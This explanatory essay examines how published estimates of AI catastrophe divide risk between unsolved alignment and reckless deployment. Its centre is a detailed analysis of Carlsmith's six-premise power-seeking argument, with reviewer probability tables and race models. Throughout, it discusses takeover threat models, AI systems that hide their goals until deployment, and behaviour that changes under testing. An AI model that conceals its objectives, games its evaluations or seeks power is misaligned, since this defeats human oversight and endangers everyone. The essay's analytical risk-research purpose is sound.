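# How published AI risk estimates divide the blame between unsolved alignment and reckless deployment

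## How a risk estimate can be divided

Many AI researchers and forecasters have published a probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, often called "p(doom)", and their estimates vary widely. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, needed such an estimate as the starting figure for an economic model of competing AI companies. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. The forecasting group Samotsvety gives 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 policy proposal from the AI Futures Project, which writes AI forecasts and scenarios, uses 75% for a world that develops AI at full speed.

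These figures are subjective probabilities, because no AI system has ever taken over the world and there is no past frequency to count. Each is an author's degree of belief, roughly the odds at which they would accept a bet, stated as a number so that other people can see where they disagree. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) called his estimate "highly-unstable" and reported that it drifted between about 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever considerations were on his mind. A breakdown given to two significant figures can therefore suggest more precision than the judgment behind it has.

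Risk estimates differ in the events they cover as well as in their odds. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth, with or without extinction. An AI takeover is an outcome in which misaligned AI systems, rather than humans, control the future. Most people who worry about takeover think it would be an existential catastrophe, but such a catastrophe could also happen without an AI takeover, for example if a dictator ruled forever with the help of perfectly obedient machines.

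One explanation for these outcomes is technical. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, and if it is hard enough, even careful and well-meaning developers will fail at it or succeed too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026) that even ten years would probably be too short if humans did all the research themselves.

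The other explanation is reckless deployment, in which people build, use or release a system although they know the danger or could have checked for it. Deployment is the point at which a system leaves testing and gains influence in the real world, including through use inside the company that built it. The motive is often racing, in which developers or states cut safety work because they fear a rival will get there first. Misuse also belongs on the human side, because people can do harm through AI systems that do what they ask, without any failure of alignment.

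The split matters because the remedies differ. More alignment research does nothing to stop a dictator whose AI systems obey him, and a treaty that slows everybody down is of limited use if nobody would solve alignment in the extra time. But the same person can hold both explanations. Kokotajlo thinks researchers would probably solve alignment under a well-run international slowdown, and expects that they won't solve it in time. Whether that counts as a technical failure or a failure of patience depends partly on how the estimate is written down.

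### Chains, categories and levels of effort

An author who writes a chain breaks the road to catastrophe into steps, gives each step a conditional probability (the probability of one thing given that another is true), and multiplies. Carlsmith's six-premise argument is a well-known case. With three steps the total is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

It's tempting to read blame off the steps, and the arithmetic doesn't allow it. Halve p₁ and P halves. Halve p₃ instead and P halves just the same. Set any step to zero and the whole risk disappears. So if one step reads "alignment is hard" and another reads "somebody deploys the system anyway", each accounts for all of the risk, in the sense that fixing it would remove the lot. The sizes of the steps don't help either. A step at 95% hardly lowers the total, while a step at 40% lowers it a great deal, which shows where the author thinks the story is likeliest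 to stop. To assign blame, one would need to know how far each step would move if somebody worked on it, and a bare chain leaves that out. (Even "the whole risk disappears" holds only inside the chain. As Carlsmith notes, a catastrophe could still happen with one of his premises false, so his product is a lower bound.)

Other authors list separate categories of bad outcome and add them up, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano does. This looks much more like a division of blame, since every category comes with its own points. The trouble is that addition is only legitimate when the categories don't overlap. For two outcomes A and B,

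P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and the last term can be large. Suppose a government, afraid of a rival, rushes a half-tested system into its army and loses control of it. That is racing, and it is also misalignment. An author with a list has to file the case somewhere, and the filing rule decides the split.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) avoids the problem by giving no probability. It treats misalignment, harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment as distinct pathways that interact, and warns against combining them in one universal risk equation. The outcomes it considers also overlap: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. This approach is sensible for a paper that describes mechanisms, but it doesn't help someone decide how to allocate funding.

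The remaining form gives the risk at several levels of effort, where effort means everything that companies, governments and researchers do to avoid catastrophe, from safety research to slowing down. No-effort risk is the probability of takeover if nobody tries specially to prevent it. Expected-effort risk is the probability given the effort the author expects, and most published figures are of this kind. Best-effort risk is the probability under the strongest effort the author considers possible. Ryan Greenblatt's Plans A to D take this form. So does a worked example from the AI Futures Project, which gives a 75% chance of irreversible takeover at full speed and about 40% if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The group offers both figures only as an illustration.

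Subtraction, unlike a chain, gives the 35 points that this particular policy would remove, but the remaining 40% isn't purely technical risk. It applies to a scenario in which the United States stays ahead of China throughout, so some of it still comes from racing. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% under a verified slowdown that both countries join, which suggests how much risk the constraint might add (if "total catastrophe" and "takeover" are close enough to compare). The no-effort case is also hard to define. A company that does nothing special about takeover will still train its product to follow instructions, because customers want that, and it's unclear whether this should count as effort.

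### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster doesn't know how hard alignment will be, and considers only two possible responses, doing nothing and responding in the best way possible.

| Alignment turns out to be | Probability | Takeover risk with no effort | Takeover risk with the best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Medium | 40% | 60% | 10% |
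| Hard | 30% | 95% | 80% |

Weighting each row by its probability gives the no-effort risk:

0.3 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% + 0.3 × 95% = 54%

The same sum over the last column gives a best-effort risk of 28%. The forecaster thinks the world will make the best effort with probability 30%, whatever the difficulty, and no effort otherwise. So the expected-effort risk is

0.7 × 54% + 0.3 × 28% ≈ 46%

which is the single figure that would end up in a newspaper.

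Fixing one cause at a time shows how much risk each fix would remove. If alignment were certain to be easy, only the top row would count, and the risk would be 0.7 × 5%, or 3.5%, which is about 43 points lower. If the best effort were certain but the difficulty stayed unknown, the risk would be 28%, which is about 18 points lower. These reductions add up to 61 points, but the total risk is only 46%. As shares of that total, the difficulty of alignment accounts for 92% and the weak response for 39%.

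There is no mistake in the sums. Many of the forecaster's catastrophes need both causes, and either fix would have prevented them, so each fix gets full credit. Sorting the 46 points by what would have prevented them makes this visible (assuming that neither fix ever causes a catastrophe of its own):

- 28 points happen even with the best effort, and only an easier problem could have helped.
- About 1 point (0.3 × 0.7 × 5%) comes from worlds where alignment is easy and nobody bothered, and only more effort would have helped.
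- About 17 points need a problem that isn't easy and a world that isn't trying, and either fix would nearly always have prevented them.

Most of the 17 come from the medium row, where effort makes the biggest difference. The hard row contributes only about 3, because effort barely helps there.

### Why the shares can pass 100%

Epidemiologists have long faced this problem with the attributable fraction, the proportion of a disease that would disappear without a given exposure. This is the same calculation as fixing one cause at a time. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study of smoking, gives the example of heart disease caused by a combination of smoking, inactivity and eating too few fruits and vegetables. Each such case counts against all three risk factors, so the fractions can sum to more than 100%.

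So nobody can get one share by subtracting another from 100%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how this mistake was made with breast cancer, when reports that the major risk factors explained about 25% of the disease led to the claim that 75% remained unexplained. In the invented example, the same mistake would be to subtract weak effort's 39% from 100% and conclude that alignment difficulty's share is 61%. Calculated the same way as the 39%, its share is 92%.

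*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* offers a remedy. It builds on the "causal pie" model, in which a pie is a set of causes that together produce a case, and assigns weights to whole pies so that the weights sum to exactly 100%. The list of 28, 1 and 17 points is a rough version of this. It adds up, but it includes a mixed category that can't be assigned to either cause alone. For a reader who wants to know who or what is at fault, the size of the mixed category is probably the most useful number, and published estimates rarely give enough information to calculate it.

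One could instead remove the causes one at a time and credit each with the resulting drop in risk. The shares then add up to the total, but they depend on the order of removal, as Gan shows with a model of three companies. Each company chooses how much computing power to put into making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Two forces push them to hurry. They compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds and neglects the rest. With both forces at work, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 12% without the competition, 33% without the neglect of shared danger, and 6% without either. Competition therefore accounts for 91% of the avoidable risk if it is removed first and 39% if it is removed last. The average of the two orders is 65%.

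Averaging the two orders is a reasonable convention, but it adds no information about the world. The average also changes with the assumed level of danger. When Gan refits the model so that full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest's average share drops to 44%, and neglect of shared danger gets the larger share. Gan says these are scenario numbers, and both forces are kinds of racing. Still, if the split between two kinds of haste depends this much on the assumed danger, a split between haste and technical difficulty deserves at least as much suspicion.

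The invented forecaster also assumed that the world's effort doesn't depend on how hard alignment is, but the two are probably correlated. A harder problem needs a stronger response, and might provoke one if early failures are frightening enough. An easier problem might provoke a weaker one. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the pace stayed the same, but the companies use the extra safety to go faster, and the risk ends up at 66%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race, is more pessimistic about whether alarm would slow companies down. The danger falls on every racer alike, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, and a bigger catastrophe deters nobody. Both results come from equations and aren't evidence about how real companies behave, but they are reason enough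 not to treat effort and difficulty as independent.

Hidden misalignment makes it even harder to separate unsolved alignment from reckless deployment. Kokotajlo worries that a capable system that knows its situation could conceal its goals until concealment no longer mattered. Developers might run every test they have, see clean results, deploy, and look careless after a disaster. Whether they were reckless depends on whether a working check existed, which is a technical question. If a check existed but would have taken another year, and a rival was six months behind, skipping it would involve both unsolved alignment and reckless deployment.

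## Carlsmith's six-premise argument

In April 2021 Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wrote a six-premise argument that ends in an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave a probability and his reasons for every premise, so a reader can find the steps that technical and human failure share. For example, a developer whose system fooled its tests and a developer who never bothered to test pass through the same steps.

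Carlsmith restricted the question to AI systems that seek power in ways their designers didn't intend. That leaves out misuse and any catastrophe that misaligned systems might cause without seeking power. A low estimate from him therefore doesn't imply a low risk from, for example, dictators using obedient AI.

### The systems and the steps

Carlsmith calls the dangerous systems "APS systems", for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Planning means it makes and carries out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means the model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, makes plans but has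 no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. An APS system need not match humans at everything, and a group of smaller programs working together can qualify.

Power helps with almost any objective, so a strategically aware planner with the wrong objective has a reason to acquire money, computers and influence, and to stop people from switching it off. Carlsmith gives a small-scale example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents earned rewards only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps in their arena. He treats the link between wrong objectives and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could be false, since training will select strongly against any power-seeking that people can see.

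He also distinguishes full from practical alignment. Bad objectives would never make a fully aligned system misbehave, whatever physically possible input it received. A practically aligned system has to meet that standard only on the inputs it will actually receive. The argument needs only practical alignment, and only for power-seeking. Carlsmith compares this with hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. Bob's motives needn't be a problem if the client pays him for the work, keeps him away from the company bank account, and can count on the law to discourage theft. If Bob were a much better hacker, the same precautions might fail.

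The table shortens his premises. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true, and the last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Final risk if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
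| 3. Practically aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

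Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises. When he used low-end and high-end values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Reviewers have since disputed both his numbers and his decision to multiply so many of them.

The first two premises are mostly about demand. The 65% for the first is Carlsmith's own forecast, which draws on Open Philanthropy's research into when advanced AI will arrive, and he invites readers to replace it. The 80% for the second depends on a broad sense of "incentives". If people want tables, and the cheapest way to make one is out of flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. The other 20% allows for collections of specialized programs doing the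 work without anything that plans strategically. He says he hasn't thought about the sixth premise very much.

In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. He gave only the total, so readers can't tell which premises he revised, but the table's last column rules out some explanations. If he kept the same structure, becoming certain about any one of APS systems, incentives or the trillion dollars of damage would not have been enough. Only premise 3 or premise 5 could have raised the total past 10% by itself, and either would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%. Several smaller changes together could also have done it. Raising the first two premises to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives 9.9%.

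### Where alignment stops and deployment starts

Premise 3 depends on human judgment as well as technical difficulty, so premises 3 and 4 don't divide into a technical step and a human one. Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building practically aligned systems with that of building misaligned ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway". Whether a system is attractive depends on what the people in charge believe, what their rivals are doing and how much risk they will tolerate. If more cautious companies faced the same engineering problem, premise 3 would be less likely, because fewer misaligned systems would tempt them.

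Carlsmith's own figures support this reading. In an appendix he compresses the argument into three premises and drops the one about incentives. His probability for premise 3 then falls from 40% to 35%, on the ground that a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive when nobody has a strong incentive to build it. For the 35% to fit his other numbers, the probability in a world without strong incentives has to be about 15%:

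0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%

The figures are too rough for the 15% to be reliable. Still, if weak demand cuts the probability by more than half, premise 3 can't be about engineering alone.

Because of the word "practically", an operator's decisions can also determine whether a system counts as aligned. Suppose two companies own identical copies of a system that would seek power if it could reach the open internet. One company keeps its copy permanently on an isolated network, and the other connects its copy to everything. By Carlsmith's definition, the isolated copy is practically aligned and the connected copy isn't.

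Premise 4 adds that the misaligned systems together cause a trillion dollars of damage in 2021 prices, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. It does not require that the deployers knew of the danger or could have found out. Premise 3 likewise applies "even if relevant decision-makers don't know this". The probability therefore covers the damage whether it follows from recklessness or from bad luck after honest testing.

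Carlsmith acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote about a designer who thinks a system is fairly likely to seek power, doesn't want it to, and deploys it anyway. He counts the resulting behavior as unintended, which makes it misalignment, but concedes that this "isn't particularly principled". His argument therefore has no separate step for recklessness, and readers can't tell how much of his total estimate comes from it.

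### Why anyone would deploy a dangerous system

Carlsmith thinks the starting assumption should be that people will be cautious about AI, just as most people would stop flying if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air. A company whose cleaning robots killed cats would have trouble selling them, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which he dates to 2017, cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in canceled orders. So he needs to explain why anyone would deploy a misaligned system.

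His explanation is a simple model of the decision. The people in charge have some belief about whether the system is practically aligned. They also expect certain costs and benefits if it is, and others if it isn't. If p is their own probability that the system is aligned, deployment is worth

p × (value if aligned) + (1 − p) × (value if misaligned)

and they compare this with the alternatives, such as more testing, retraining or scrapping the project. Several things affect p: how hard they looked for problems, how good their tools were, how closely the tests resembled real use, and whether the system was deceiving them. The benefits include profit, power, prestige, cures for diseases and getting there before someone else. Some of these benefits arrive even if the system is misaligned, because it may be profitable for years before it causes trouble, or the company may expect to contain the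 trouble when it comes.

An invented example shows how different errors can lead to the same decision. Suppose companies count only their own gains and losses, not the harm to everybody else. One company gains 10 if its system is aligned, loses 100 if it isn't, and gains nothing by waiting. If it puts the probability of alignment at 95%, deployment is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so it deploys. At 85%, deployment is worth −6.5, so it waits. Now suppose the evidence supports only 50%. A company that estimates 95% will deploy because it has misjudged the system. A company that correctly estimates 50% will also deploy if success is worth 200 to it, since 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 50.

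The first of Carlsmith's four risk factors is an externality. As with carbon emissions, the person who decides whether to deploy a system bears only a small part of the harm it could do. Competition makes this worse, because safety work takes time away from capability work, and one developer's shortcuts put pressure on the others. Carlsmith doesn't think a race to the bottom is inevitable. Drug companies also gain a lot by being first, but regulation, liability and market pressure have mostly kept them from abandoning safety.

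The number of developers matters because one careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of 20 developers has a 95% chance of being careful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is careless is 64%. These numbers are invented too, and real developers aren't independent, because if alignment turned out to be easy, it would be easy for all of them. Developers who skimp on safety may also improve their systems faster, so the least cautious ones could end up with the most powerful systems.

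Nobody wants a system that ignores instructions, so blatantly misaligned systems never reach the market. But this also means that people will deploy the systems that perform well in tests, including any that would behave differently afterward. Carlsmith thinks this is one of the central reasons to expect misaligned systems in use. Such systems will have shown that they can do valuable things, and developers will find it increasingly hard to hold them back.

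Deception could make test results misleading. A system with long-term goals gains influence from deployment, so it has a reason to behave well until then. Carlsmith cites a rudimentary case from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop replicating during it. When he randomized the test's inputs, they evolved to replicate fast only some of the time, and some passed. The organisms didn't plan any of this, so the case is weak evidence about scheming, but it is good evidence that selection against visible misbehavior can favor hidden misbehavior.

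### The enhanced chimpanzees

Carlsmith illustrates the temptation with an invented story in which scientists engineer chimpanzees much more intelligent than humans. The scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimps can design vaccines, clean-energy prototypes and winning military strategies, and they will do so if the rewards are right. But they don't care about being helpful, and they would take power for themselves if they saw a good opportunity.

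Then a pandemic begins, and somebody uses the chimps because they could produce a vaccine quickly. Others use them to win a Senate race or make a billion dollars, and people who refuse to use them lose elections and fall behind their competitors. Each use gives the chimps a little more influence, until some of them are in a position where they would benefit from taking power.

The disaster doesn't require deception or ignorance, since everyone in the story can know what the chimps are like. The story assumes from the start that the chimps don't share human goals, so it doesn't address how hard alignment is. Breeders who could give the animals better motives would face a different choice, and AI developers have some control over their systems' objectives. The analogy is therefore good support for the claim that people will use systems they distrust, but it doesn't support the claim that trustworthy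 systems are much harder to build.

### Deceived, overconfident and knowing deployers

Carlsmith's model and examples contain three types of deployer, though he doesn't classify them himself. A deceived deployer has the wrong p because the system concealed its objectives. An overconfident deployer has the wrong p without any concealment, because the system behaved well in every test and the testers assumed it would keep doing so with new knowledge, users and opportunities. A knowing deployer has roughly the right p but deploys anyway because the potential gain is large or a rival is close.

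A deceived or overconfident deployer is reckless if a working check existed. If none did, the fault lies with unsolved alignment, or with whoever chose to build such a system before anyone could test it. Unsolved alignment also contributes when people knowingly deploy a misaligned system, because almost all of them would choose an equally capable aligned system at the same price. Carlsmith calls the extra cost or lost capability of the safe version the "alignment tax", and a knowing deployer is someone who won't accept it.

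He gives no shares for the three. He describes successful deception as a fairly specific behavior that requires a system to care about the longer term, have something to gain from deployment and avoid detection, and he's unsure how common it will be. He seems less doubtful that people will deploy such systems knowingly. He finds it plausible that people will at some point use existing systems even though nearly all reasonably cautious developers know those systems would seek power in some realistic circumstances.

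Early failures, which Carlsmith calls "warning shots", should help by making some overconfident deployers more cautious. Companies did report models misbehaving in tests in 2026. But Carlsmith gives several reasons not to count on warnings. A developer who penalizes a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people catch. More capable systems will make fewer visible mistakes whether or not anyone has fixed their objectives, so a decline in incidents could mean either that the problem has gone away or that it has become harder to see. Warnings also do nothing about deployers who already understand the risk and accept it. He notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and emissions are still a problem.

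### Where his reassurance comes from

Carlsmith thinks a catastrophe by 2070 is unlikely. If premise 3 were certain, meaning that practically aligned systems would be much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones, the final risk would be 12.8%. If premise 4 were certain instead, the risk would be 7.9%, and if both were certain, it would be 19.8%. On these figures, the chance that alignment proves manageable lowers his estimate more than his trust in the people who deploy AI does.

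His reasons for giving a 60% chance that premise 3 is false mostly fit that description. Strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. Developers may be able to limit what a system can do and where it operates, with help from other AI systems and from monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet. Undetected deception might be rare. But he also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance, and the threat of lawsuits, regulation, public anger and personal harm to make companies reluctant to deploy a system they're unsure about. These last reasons are partly about trust in deployers.

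The 35% chance Carlsmith gives to premise 4 being false also rests on both human and technical reasons. Two concern how people would behave. He expects a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure, and the premise is true only if the world responds to them inadequately. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. His remaining, technical reason is that the misaligned systems might have limited abilities or short time horizons. He doesn't go higher than 35% because there are many developers, their sense of responsibility is uneven, and he is pessimistic about international coordination.

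We can test how much the mixture matters by splitting premise 3 into two invented sub-steps, that practical alignment is hard and that the misaligned systems are nonetheless tempting enough to deploy. Many pairs of probabilities multiply to Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, and the table shows two of them. "No restraint" means that the temptation sub-step and premise 4 are both certain.

| How the 40% divides | Risk if alignment is sure to be hard | Risk if deployers show no restraint |
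|---|---|---|
| 50% hard × 80% tempting | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| 80% hard × 50% tempting | 6.4% | 15.8% |

The two kinds of reassurance matter about equally under the 50/80 split, but trust in deployers matters more than twice as much under the 80/50 split. Both rows slightly overstate the role of that trust because they attribute all of premise 4 to it, including the part about limited technology. Carlsmith writes more about the difficulty of alignment than about the restraint of companies, so the ordering of 12.8% and 7.9% is probably right, though the gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

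Premise 5 lowers the total as much as premise 3. Carlsmith gives a 60% chance that humanity would stop the damage before it becomes permanent, even after it reaches a trillion dollars. He points out that people have held back from technologies before. High-profile accidents slowed nuclear power in several countries, and ethical objections have largely prevented human cloning. He is less hopeful if AI capabilities rise very fast, because there would be little time to learn from one failure before the next. He also worries that governments might correct individual incidents while the underlying alignment problem remains unsolved.

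His 5% is therefore an expected-effort risk. Regulation, testing, public alarm and emergency measures already lower his probabilities for premises 3, 4 and 5, and he doesn't estimate how high those probabilities would be without these influences. Setting all three to 100% would give 49%, so his no-effort risk within the chain lies between 5% and 49%, which is too wide a range to be of much use. His premises don't yield a best-effort risk.

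### Difficulty and competence in the later essays

Since 2025 Carlsmith has been publishing a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. The series covers a narrower class of systems than his 2021 report, which didn't require superintelligence. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the first essay, concerns "full-blown superintelligences". But Carlsmith defines the problem itself more broadly in introducing the series, as getting safe access to the benefits of superintelligence despite the incentives to build faster than others and the variety of people who might proceed unsafely. Racing is therefore part of what he now calls the alignment problem, and it is a misreading to class him as a technical pessimist because he says "alignment" is the danger.

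Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, from March 2025, comes closer to a division of blame. It separates a "problem profile" from a "competence profile". The problem profile is the set of technical facts that people can't change, such as which kinds of training produce systems that scheme. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which civilization would avoid losing control. Avoiding it includes what he calls "costly non-failure", in which humanity stays in control by giving up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. The probability of failure is then a sum over all the possible problem profiles:

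P(failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(failure given that profile)

The invented forecaster's table with easy, medium and hard rows had the same form. In that table, a harder problem raises the probability of the harder rows, while more competence lowers the risk within each row. Carlsmith's essay separates these two effects, which the six premises did not, but it gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to update the 2021 figures.

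He divides competence into three abilities. "Safety progress" is the ability to build more capable systems safely, "risk evaluation" is the ability to tell how dangerous the next system would be, and "capability restraint" is the ability to hold back when it would be too dangerous. His analogy is an expedition into a dark cave where toxic slime releases poison gas if anyone touches it. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime, a weak flashlight for finding it, and the option of standing still. Deceived and overconfident deployers are poor at risk evaluation, while knowing deployers see the danger and fail to hold back.

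Competence includes safety progress, so a careful and united world whose researchers fail to find a method in time counts as insufficiently competent, even though nobody in it has been reckless. The problem profile isn't purely technical either. One feature Carlsmith lists there is how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an AI agent's reasoning readable to humans. The size of that loss may be a fixed technical fact, but it leads to danger only if developers are competing. The line between difficulty and competence is clearer than the one between premises 3 and 4, but some cases still involve both.

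The practical advice that follows is to raise competence where extra effort adds the most safety, without demanding a method that would work no matter how hard the problem is. Carlsmith thinks that insisting on provable safety could draw effort away from cruder measures that would help more. But he also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to plans that amount to accepting death if it is.

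### Racing and restraint

Carlsmith had changed jobs by the time he wrote a later essay on restraint. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He writes the essays in his own name, but his job at Anthropic is relevant to readers weighing his views on whether AI companies should slow down.

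In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that the race among AI deployers may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it. In a stag hunt, hunters do best by cooperating, and each abandons the hunt only if he expects the others to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In his example with two countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

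If a country values extinction at 0 and a future it leads at 1, rushing while its rival waits is worth 0.5, and waiting together is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared future. If the rival is going to wait, the country should therefore wait too, provided it values a shared future at more than about 0.56 (0.5 ÷ 0.9). If the rival is going to rush, the country should rush. Mutual waiting and mutual rushing can each sustain themselves, and a government that announces that its rival will certainly defect makes mutual rushing more likely.

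The model assumes that both sides believe the numbers. Carlsmith points out that a government or company that thinks the risk is imaginary will rush regardless of what others do, and wouldn't sign an agreement to slow down together. Such an actor needs better evidence, while one that recognizes the risk needs assurance that its rival will slow down too. Because the remedies differ, it matters which kind of deployer is most likely, though the 2021 premises don't distinguish them.

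Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both regulation within one country and restraint between countries, but he is more hopeful about regulation. He thinks governments should require AI companies to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that a neutral third party should approve them. This is harder between rivals such as the United States and China because safety cases contain secrets, and an international inspector who can judge whether a system is safe may also be able to leak how it works. He also thinks restraint can do harm by concentrating control over AI in too few hands or by letting authoritarian states catch up.

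To gauge how long a pause could last, Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% would take about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress, and AI systems that do AI research might speed it up. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending systems for at least a few years, and he expects those early years to be the most valuable for alignment research.

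Delay has drawbacks, because people keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and other threats to civilization remain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that if only people alive today count, a pause of a few years is about the most that makes sense. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and is more favorable to waiting. He assumes a background death rate of 0.75% a year and a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On those assumptions, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

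## The same argument with other people's numbers

Carlsmith's 5% estimate comes from his own answers to six questions. Open Philanthropy asked other people to read a draft of his argument and fill in a form with a space for a probability after each premise. Carlsmith published their answers with his replies in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Ten reviewers agreed to be named. Four are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. The others are Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, most of whom work on AI risk. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist stayed anonymous.

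In 2023 Carlsmith reported a second set of answers, this time from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The company Good Judgment ran the exercise, and Open Philanthropy funded it. The forecasters answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform. The table gives their medians from May 2023. As before, each probability is conditional on the earlier premises.

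| Reviewer | 1. Possible by 2070 | 2. Strong incentives | 3. Aligned systems much harder to build | 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 5. Humanity loses power | 6. This is a catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
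| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
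| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none given | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, preferred three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He chose the six figures in his row quickly as a check, and they multiply to 69%. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, pointed out that his total would be about 1.3% if he used Carlsmith's figure for timing. Garfinkel, who answered the same questions, called himself somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith. The computer scientist in the table may have misread the last premise.

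### Where the answers differ most

The next table compares the highest and lowest answers on the three premises that matter most for dividing the blame. It omits the computer scientist, who gave only limits, and the superforecasters, whose figures are medians. One unusual answer can determine a ratio, so the last column leaves out the highest and lowest answers.

| Premise | Lowest | Highest | Ratio | Ratio without the extremes |
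|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (mainly technical) | 0.1% | 90% | 900 | 5.3 |
| 4 (deployment) | 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 5 (containment) | 0.5% | 95% | 190 | 4.8 |

The spread is widest on premise 3 and narrowest on premise 4, but the ratio of 900 on premise 3 is almost entirely due to Thorstad. Ratios also understate disagreement between high estimates. On premise 4, 95% is only about three times 30%, but the chances of the premise being false are 5% and 70%, a factor of 14. If we compare the chances of each premise being false, again without the extremes, the factor is about 4 on premise 3, 14 on premise 4 and 16 on premise 5. So the reviewers disagree at least as much about whether people would stop the damage as about the technical problem.

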